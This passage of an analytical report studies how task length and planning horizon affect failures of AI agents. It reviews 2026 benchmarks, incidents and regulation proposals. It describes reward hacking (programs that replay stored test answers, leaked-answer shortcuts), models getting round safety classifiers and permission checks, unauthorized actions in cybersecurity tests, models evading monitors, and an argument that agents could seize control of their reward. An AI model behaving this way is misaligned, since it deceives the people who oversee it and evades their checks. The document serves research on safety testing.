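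A time horizon also counts successes regardless of how the agent achieved them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, points out that METR's 2025 test setup didn't check for reward hacking, so an agent that cheated would have scored higher. We need benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that measure more than success to find out how agents go wrong on long tasks.

### More requirements, more chances to fail

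*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and filling in a form. The benchmark records whether the agent completes each task and also gives partial scores, using an average of 27 checks per task.

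The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. Models completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

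Some of this fall would happen even if length had no effect on how well an agent works. Suppose an agent meets each requirement of a task 95% of the time, independently of the others, and completes the task only if it meets them all.

| Number of requirements | Average share of requirements met | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 27 | 95% | 25% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

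The agent is equally reliable in every row, and completion falls only because the longer tasks have more requirements.

The number of requirements can't account for all of the decline, because agents also did worse on the individual checks. Averaged over five models, the partial score was below 30% on 76% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 57% of the medium-length tasks and 44% of those that take less than half an hour. This breakdown suggests that partial scores fell as tasks got longer, although the paper describes them as staying high on the longest tasks.

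Running out of steps doesn't seem to be the reason either, at least for GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. The agent lacks the pop-up's position at the moment of the click, and it would have the same problem in a ten-second task.

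### Bigger programs, thinner tests

The tests that an agent uses to check its work can also cover less of a long task than of a short one. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The programs ranged from a parser for a common data format, which took the researchers about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, which took them about 110,000.

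For each program, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times while revising its code. Each visible test covered one feature. Hidden tests covered the same features in combination, as people would use them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

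Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent can read in the specification that people will combine the features, but the visible tests don't reward it for making the combinations work. In this report's terms, working combinations are therefore an unrewarded feature, not an unseen one.

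Almost all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. For programs over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs, and some large programs were easy to divide into separate parts.

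Longer programs had far fewer visible tests for their size. The last column below divides the average number of tests by the average length.

| Length of the researchers' version | Number of programs | Average length in lines | Average number of visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
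| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

The agents therefore had a less complete proxy reward on the longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues similarly explain that possible interactions between the program's features multiply much faster than the tests do. A benchmark in which the number of tests grew as fast as the program might show a smaller effect of task length.

The researchers tried adding visible tests that combined features. This should have closed the gap if the missing reward had been the agents' only problem. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but it grew by 25 points for a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and hardly changed for several other programs. The researchers conclude that better tests help when the agent can do the work but has no incentive to, and can widen the gap when the work is too difficult.

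This fits what they found when they read the programs. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written each feature separately, without the shared structure the features needed to work together. An honest programmer with limited skill might make the same mistake, so calling it reward hacking stretches the term. This mistake also helps explain why more capable models had smaller gaps, even though strong and weak models did equally well on the visible tests.

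One of the rare deliberate cases shows how an exploit can be selected without long-range planning. An agent working on the compiler first produced a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that only reproduced stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the agent's attempts kept the second program because its visible score was higher. More searching generally didn't remove the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several setups the worst cases became worse. That is an effect of the amount of optimization, which can grow with a task's length even if the planning horizon stays the same.

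### The step an agent can't check

Thaman's benchmark varies the number of steps more directly. It contains four kinds of work, including processing data and searching computer logs, each with up to six stages. Agents can do the work honestly or take shortcuts, such as using leaked answers or inventing the output of a stage they skipped. In chains of two to seven tasks, each task after the first needs the results of the one before.

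Longer chains generally had more exploits, but we would expect this even if agents behaved the same way at every step. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, it will take at least one shortcut in 2.0% of two-step chains, 4.9% of five-step chains and 6.8% of seven-step chains.

The exploit rate was low in the shortest chains, rose moderately up to four steps, and jumped to an average of 8.1% at five. It then leveled off or fell slightly at six and seven. A constant risk at each step would produce neither the jump nor the leveling off.

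Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one the agent can't check for itself. In the first four steps, it can confirm that the data have the right format or that the totals agree. At the fifth, the grader uses data or criteria that the agent has no access to. In the data-processing chain, for example, the agent must train a model that works on records it has never seen. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has less reason to do it instead of taking a shortcut.

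If that is right, the jump comes from missing information as much as from length, because the hidden criteria are a feature the agent can't see. It would also explain why exploits didn't keep rising at six steps, since the agent had already reached the part it couldn't check.

The uncheckable step always came fifth, though, so the effect of its position can't be separated from the effect of its lack of feedback. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as checking dates, showed the same general trend, with exploits in 2.3% of five-step chains. Thaman describes the uncheckable fifth step only for the main tasks, so something else probably contributes to the rise. The counts are also small. The 13 models each ran five chains of each length, so a rate of 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

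In a second comparison, with much more data, Thaman made a harder version of each task, with the same shortcuts available but more honest work to do. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls (commands the agent runs) instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. The harder versions had no more stages than the originals, which suggests that the amount of honest work matters as well as the number of stages. But they also had tighter limits on time and memory and more hidden checks, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the extra work.

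In these results, how easily agents could take shortcuts mattered more than task length. Thaman kept the tasks the same length but protected the grading process and restricted the files that agents could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%.

### Attempts that earn nothing

Desai, Hu and colleagues' *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses far longer tasks. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each of its 20 tasks, which include rewriting a large program in another language and building a working copy of a chat service. The researchers tested 13 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and manages its work. They ran each combination five times on every task, 1,300 runs in total, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

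An AI judge read the record of every run and looked for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to get around the grading. None of these 132 submissions earned any reward.

The grading held up partly because, before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and revised the task if it found any. During the runs they restricted internet access on some tasks, and their hidden tests included checks for common forms of cheating. Very long tasks can therefore have strong checks, though these take a lot of work to build.

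The researchers acknowledge that the audit could detect only exploits that left traces. An agent that fitted its work to the visible tests might have earned a reward without anyone noticing. The true rate of attempts is therefore probably higher than 13.8%, and the number that succeeded may not be zero.

GPT-5.5 submitted a clear exploit in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. Both models had the same tasks, so task length can't explain the difference. The scaffold also seems to matter. In a closer study of some of the failed runs, exploits accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one scaffold and 24% with another.

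SWE-Marathon can't show whether agents cheat more on longer tasks, because it has no short tasks to compare them with. The gap between its 13.8% and the 8.1% in Thaman's five-step chains doesn't show that exploits increase with length either, because the two studies tested different models and counted different things as attempts.

Cheating also accounted for only 15% of the 526 failures that the researchers could attribute to the agent, while 42% came from code that didn't work and 31% from running out of time. Nearly all the failed runs showed signs of poor checking, and Desai and colleagues think that better tests by the agent could have revealed the problem before it submitted its work.

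### Losing track of what matters

A long task gives an agent more to remember, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The median SWE-Marathon run used 7.6 million tokens in total, mostly from rereading the same material. When the record of a run gets too long, a scaffold may replace the earlier parts with a summary. With one scaffold, none of the 71 graded runs that used summaries succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the graded runs without summaries.

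A summary can hide a feature from the agent partway through a task. If it leaves out a requirement that the agent read in the first hour, then in the sixth hour the agent can't tell this task from one without that requirement. This is state aliasing caused by the agent's memory rather than its sensors. But the 71 failures don't prove that summaries caused them, because agents that are already stuck tend to produce more text, which makes a summary more likely. Stuck agents also repeated themselves, in one run making the same tool call 877 times in a row.

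The computer tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* give more direct evidence about unseen features. The researchers labeled each task with the kinds of difficulty it contained, then read the runs of three models to see whether the agent reached each difficulty and whether it failed because of it. These checks matter because, even when a task contains hidden information, an agent may fail for an unrelated reason before that information becomes relevant.

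Agents were weakest at inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources, and noticing changes during the task. In the expense claim, some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report, so the agent has to realize that it needs them and look for them. In another task, the agent processes purchase orders while colleagues send messages that change the budget and the approved suppliers. Agents often kept following the old rules after the new ones had arrived.

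Agents could have found most of this information by looking for it. An agent with an outdated budget can reread its messages, whereas the self-driving car that had never learned about ambulances couldn't fix that gap in its knowledge on the road. But agents rarely checked, and they spent less than 7% of their activity on noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

These failures may explain part of the effect of length, because a longer task leaves more time for rules to change and for the agent to forget facts. But they may also have little to do with length. A ten-minute task with one hidden fact could be harder for an agent than a two-hour task with complete instructions.

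The researchers also checked some tasks for side effects. One agent was mixing audio on a computer with only about 398 megabytes of free disk space. It noticed this but downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files anyway and filled the disk, which is what we would expect if disk space was missing from its goals. Another agent published a project with a secret access key in one of the files. It apparently never noticed the key, so a stronger instruction to avoid filling disks or breaking things would not have helped.

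### Would a shorter planning horizon have prevented these failures?

These benchmarks give the same agents tasks of different lengths without changing how far ahead they plan, whereas the gridworld with the camera kept the task the same and changed the optimization horizon. So we can't tell from a rise in failures on longer tasks whether an agent that planned less far ahead would have failed less. We can only ask what changing the planning horizon would probably do to each kind of failure.

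Shortening an agent's planning horizon would probably do little to prevent most of the exploits, because an agent doesn't need to care about the distant future to prefer an easier way through the present step. The program that stored the answers to the visible tests got its reward the next time the tests ran. Among the models in Thaman's study that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, and the examples he quotes are about saving time or effort on the work at hand. One model reasoned that looking at a file of precomputed results would be more efficient than searching the raw logs. A short enough horizon would, however, remove the reason to prepare an exploit that required hours of unrewarded work.

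A longer horizon could have helped avoid the failure of the database that broke when users combined its features. Building a common structure takes extra work at the start but makes later features easier to add. An agent that cared about passing the later visible tests might therefore build one, and the hidden combinations would work as a side effect. A far-sighted agent came to look after the machine in Case B in the same way. But if separate pieces of code are enough to pass every visible test, even a very far-sighted agent has no reason to build the common structure.

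If the agent with the outdated budget expects the rules to change, it has a reason to check its messages before it finishes, and a longer horizon would give more weight to the consequences of getting the order wrong. If it assumes the rules are fixed, it sees no benefit in checking however far ahead it plans, much like the planner in Case C that didn't know about wear.

In one comparison, Thaman's study tests two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. The models have the same design and the same initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar difference in all four kinds of work. Reinforcement learning can reward an early action for what it leads to later, so R1-Zero may have exploited more tasks because it had a longer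 optimization horizon. But the reinforcement learning could also have rewarded immediate shortcuts or made the model try harder to get a high score. Thaman treats the comparison as evidence about the whole training process. Telling these explanations apart would require models that differ only in their optimization horizon.

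## How should safety tests take the horizon into account?

Safety testers often have to judge long runs from short ones. This works if risk builds up steadily. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of causing harm at each step, about 0.5% of five-step runs would cause harm, and a tester could calculate that about 9.5% of hundred-step runs would too.

The calculation fails if harm begins only beyond a certain run length. Suppose the agent in Case A knows how many steps its run will last and maximizes total output without discounting. In a five-step run, building the bigger workshop yields 4 units and working yields 5, so the agent works. In a seven-step run, building yields 8 and working yields 7, so it builds and pollutes the river. A thousand tests of five steps each would produce no failures, which would normally let the tester say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%,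 but the failure rate in seven-step runs is 100%.

### Failures that appear late in a run

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use software tools, reports that testing only an agent's first response would miss a substantial share of failures. Some agents refused a harmful request at first but carried it out later in the run. The strongest models rarely did this, but weaker ones did it much more often.

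*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and with a limit of ten, while an automated attacker tried to get the agent to behave unsafely. The clearest change was in a category called long-horizon instability, where the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The higher limit also gave the attacker more turns, so the increase doesn't show that the agents planned further ahead.

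A limit on computation can also end a test too soon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this limit in tests of cybersecurity skills. According to its *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. In one exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported that a larger token budget made little difference for older models because they soon got stuck.

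These tests measure ability, but the same limits can make an agent look safe if it runs out of tokens before completing an exploit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets stop helping models reach harder tasks. Safety testers could similarly lengthen their runs until the failure rate stops changing. But a constant failure rate doesn't prove that the runs are long enough. In Case A, the rate stays at zero for every run length from one step to five.

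### Failures that a search for long plans would miss

A tester who looks only for long-term scheming can make the opposite mistake and miss the harm a short-sighted agent does. An agent with γ = 0 never builds the polluting workshop, however long the test lasts, because it won't give up any output now, but it still wears out the machine in Case B.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why testers need to look for both secret long-term plans and workarounds used to finish a task. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no long-horizon strategic deception, but it did find rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Together with some even rarer cases involving other permission checks, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions.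 Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal, so a search for long-term plans alone could have missed these cases.

Agents can also do harm in runs that count as successful. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined records of long runs and found that agents sometimes deleted data or corrupted systems in runs that counted as solved. They also asked six leading AI models to find where each run first went wrong. Even the best model found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Testers therefore can't rely on an AI judge to notice everything, and should also check directly for damage, such as missing files.

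### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how the horizon changes the harm done by a gap, researchers would need to vary the horizon and the gap in the same experiment. They could compare four versions of an agent: one that sees a feature and is rewarded for it, one that sees it but isn't rewarded for it, one that is rewarded for it but can't see it, and one that neither sees it nor is rewarded for it. They would then test each version at several planning horizons.

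The robot with the box and the rug is a small example. The table shows its true, undiscounted reward when it plans from its model.

| What the robot is missing | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 13 |
| The rug is unrewarded | 0 | 8 |
| The rug is unseen | 0 | 8 |
| The rug is unrewarded and unseen | 0 | 8 |

Looking further ahead raises the true reward in every row, but it also increases the harm done by the gap, as the earlier comparison with the robot's twin showed. An experiment with only the last row would miss that increase. The table also shows that repairing only one gap doesn't help a robot that has both.

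Two horizons are too few to find a threshold. Effective horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps would work better. In the workshop, they would reveal the change from fast to careful work between 2 and 4 steps and the change from working to building between 4 and 8. In the version where the neighbors shut the workshop down, they would also show that the agent builds at 8 and 16 steps but not at 4 or 32. Seven horizons and four versions of the agent make 28 combinations. With 300 runs of each, researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in any given combination whose true failure rate is 1%.

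Every agent should have the same task, number of steps and way of learning. The amount of optimization is harder to equalize, so researchers should check how close each agent comes to the best possible score for its own proxy reward and horizon. In a small environment, they can calculate that score exactly.

Safety tests should calculate the true reward from measures that the agent never receives and can't train on, and they should use the same evaluation discount for every agent. They should also continue scoring after the agent stops, because otherwise an agent could delay its worst effects until after the test.

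Different explanations for the harm predict different results:

| Explanation | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| The agent invests in an exploit | An unrewarded feature does little harm at short horizons, then much more beyond a threshold |
| The agent neglects something its own later reward depends on | An unrewarded feature does harm at short horizons, and less at long ones |
| The agent makes plans from an incomplete model | An unseen feature does more harm at longer horizons, while the same feature does little harm if the agent sees it |
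| The agent is too short-sighted for the task | True reward is low at short horizons even with no gap |
| Mistakes build up over a long task | Failures are about equally common at every planning horizon, but rise in a second experiment with longer tasks |
| The agent has had more optimization | Failures rise with more training or search even if the horizon stays the same |

More than one explanation could be right, as it was for the agent that faced both Case A and Case B.

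### Changing the horizon of a language-model agent

Researchers can set γ directly in a simple planning program. A finished language-model agent has no such setting, so researchers would have to change something else that might affect how far ahead it plans.

| What the researchers change | What it controls | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training credit | How many steps of later reward count when training judges an action | The agent may have learned to plan from human writing or earlier training |
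| Stated deadline | When the agent expects to receive its score | The agent may ignore the deadline or take it as a hint about what the user wants |
| Lookahead | How many steps the scaffold simulates before each choice | Deeper simulation takes more computation, and the agent may look further ahead in its own reasoning |
| Run length | How many steps the agent can take | A longer run gives more time for mistakes, forgetting and changes in conditions |

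Varying how far ahead training assigns credit gives the clearest test of what long-horizon training does, but it requires training several models. Varying the deadline given to the agent takes much less work. The length of a run is, by itself, weak evidence about how the agent plans.

Whichever method researchers use, they should check that it worked, for example by offering the agent harmless choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. An agent that gives up 1 point now for 3 points ten steps later, but not for 2.8, is behaving as if γ were about 0.9. If a new deadline doesn't change these choices, it probably hasn't changed the planning horizon.

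*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) shows how easily two of these changes get mixed up. In this benchmark, 16 language models each ran a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its cash at the end. Costs often come weeks before the revenue they produce. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached $12.6 million, while a simple program following fixed rules reached $15.8 million.

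The researchers then cut the simulation to 50 days and told the models to maximize cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal. The result shows that the models struggle even when they don't have to last 500 days. But the stated deadline and the run length both changed, so we can't separate their effects. A new company also has to spend money before it earns any, and 50 days may not be long enough to earn it back.

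A small change would separate the two. The researchers could tell some agents that the score comes on day 50 and others that it comes on day 500, then compare all the companies on day 50. Every agent would have had the same amount of time, so only the stated deadline would differ. The researchers could then hand every company to the same rule-based program on day 51 and compare the results on day 500 to see what the agents with the early deadline had sacrificed.

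Cash is also an incomplete measure of how well someone has run a company. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished with more cash than they started with, but they lost all their customers before the end. An owner who wanted to keep the business going would presumably care how many customers remained, so that number is an unrewarded feature. Customer satisfaction affects later revenue, but the agent has to infer it from sales data and simulated social media, so it is an unseen feature. The same simulator could therefore support the full experiment, with satisfaction either visible or hidden and either included in the score or left out.

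The scaffold would have to stay the same throughout. In *CEO-Bench*, the scaffold clears the agent's history every week and keeps only a file of the agent's notes. A plan that lasts longer than a week therefore depends on what the agent writes down. Chen and colleagues found that changing the scaffold greatly changed the results, even with the same model.

### How developers and AISI tested long runs in 2026

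*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes some long-run failures that OpenAI discovered only after it had begun limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the model found a way around a restriction after about an hour, so a half-hour test would have missed the failure. In another, each step could look acceptable by itself, but together the steps got around a security check.

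OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and recommended that tests match the "horizon length" of real use, but said that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior.

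Replaying old incidents is a good way to check a repair, but it reveals less about failures nobody has seen yet. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly accepts that developers can use incidents to find an underlying problem, but warns that fixing each incident separately leaves them "sitting on a time bomb".

Realistic tests of autonomous agents can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cybersecurity test. It investigated and found that agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs of one task. If every run had the same 8% risk, a tester who ran the task ten times would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no such actions.

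In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based part of its safety argument on its models' "limited capabilities in long-horizon software tasks". That kind of evidence goes out of date as models complete longer tasks. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", and attributed its greater uncertainty to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

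No developer can test every long run. An agent with 34 tools, the number in *CEO-Bench*, can use them in about two quadrillion different sequences over ten steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, therefore recommends testing selected sequences of actions that seem dangerous and measuring how long an agent runs before it breaks a rule. It also calls for benchmarks that vary the horizon and report how performance declines. A graph of failures against run length would show a threshold that an average over all runs could hide, as long as some runs went past it.

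### Restricting long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in some agents. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. In a Center for AI Policy podcast interview with Cohen, the host gave the paper's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon.

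They worry that if people can withhold an agent's reward, a capable agent could gain by taking control of the reward and preventing anyone from interfering. In the interview, Cohen listed the assumptions behind a more detailed version of this argument. The agent has to understand the world at least as well as people do and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must also consider the possibility that tampering with the source of its reward would benefit it, and be able to investigate this without giving up much. There must also be some way for it to take control.

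Cohen thinks testers face a dilemma, because an agent given a real opportunity to escape may succeed, and an agent that recognizes a fake one has a reason to behave well until its release. A method could therefore work for years on agents that don't recognize tests and then fail on the first agent that does. This is another threshold that earlier results can't reveal, but it depends on the agent's ability rather than the length of the test.

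Monitoring caught several failures in the 2026 incidents, but perhaps only because those models were not yet capable enough to hide them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without being detected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The proposal would also stop some useful systems. Cohen accepts this, and says some long-term planning agents could be "magnificent" if people knew how to make them safely. He would relax the rules as the science improved. He has also proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about reward received before the door opens. Such an agent would have no reason to influence the outside world, but it would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with it. Others dismiss the argument as speculation, though Cohen complains that they rarely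 say which premise is wrong.

A ban on long-term planning would not prevent the harms done by short-sighted agents, such as the worn machine or bad shopping advice from a chatbot. It would also require a way to measure both capability and planning horizon. For capability, Cohen suggests listing dangerous abilities and estimating the computation and training needed to produce them.

A regulator could ask developers how long after an action a reward can still affect training. Developers would have to answer in hours of work as well as steps, because an effective horizon of 10,000 steps (γ = 0.9999) might last a few minutes if each step is a token and several weeks if each step is a long computer command. But training records might not show that an agent had learned to plan from human writing. The regulator could also test how the agent chooses between earlier and later rewards, but an agent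 that recognized the test could pretend to be short-sighted.

### Limiting how long agents act alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take without human intervention. Existing rules often depend on how much computation went into training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that a training threshold misses agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning while they work. Computation during use is also hard to count, because agents can share the work or save results for later.

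In its simplest form, his rule raises the limit one action at a time. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T−1 actions carries very low risk, regulators can accept sequences of T actions. An agent that hasn't finished after T actions has to consult a person. The developer would give the regulator the proposed limit and how to count toward it, a list of the actions the agent may take, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

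The main attraction is that the regulator doesn't have to know which feature is missing from the agent's reward or model. Osogami points out that nobody can list every possible cause of a global catastrophe or observe the whole state of the world, but an agent can record its own actions.

But extending the horizon from T−1 to T assumes that one more action adds little risk. In the workshop, the agent works in every five-step run and builds in every seven-step run. The rule wouldn't prevent this change, but it could limit the damage. In a seven-step run, the agent pours out waste for four steps and does 20 units of harm, while in a hundred-step run it would do 485. If someone were measuring the river, they could stop at seven steps. This is much less reassuring if the first failure is irreversible, as it would be in the catastrophes that concern Osogami.

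Raising the limit in small steps is also slow. If collecting the evidence for each new length took a week, going from 10 actions to 1,000 one action at a time would take about 19 years. Doubling the limit each week would take only seven weeks, but one of those increases could go far beyond a dangerous threshold. Osogami says that slowing the growth of autonomy is intentional. He acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk and that he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

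A regulator could count an agent's actions instead of measuring its planning horizon, but would first have to define an action. Osogami suggests leaving out single tokens and counting actions that affect the outside world, such as requests to other software. In *CEO-Bench*, an agent can write one program that changes the terms for thousands of customers, which would be one action if the regulator counted commands but thousands if it counted changes. A limit on actions could also catch systems that don't plan at all, such as a thermostat, which could exceed almost any limit.

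The agent's memory matters too. If a person has to approve every hundredth action, the agent's notes may still contain a plan that continues from one block of actions to the next. A person who reviewed only the latest hundred actions could approve every part of a harmful plan thousands of actions long. The regulator would therefore need to specify what the person must review, as well as how often.
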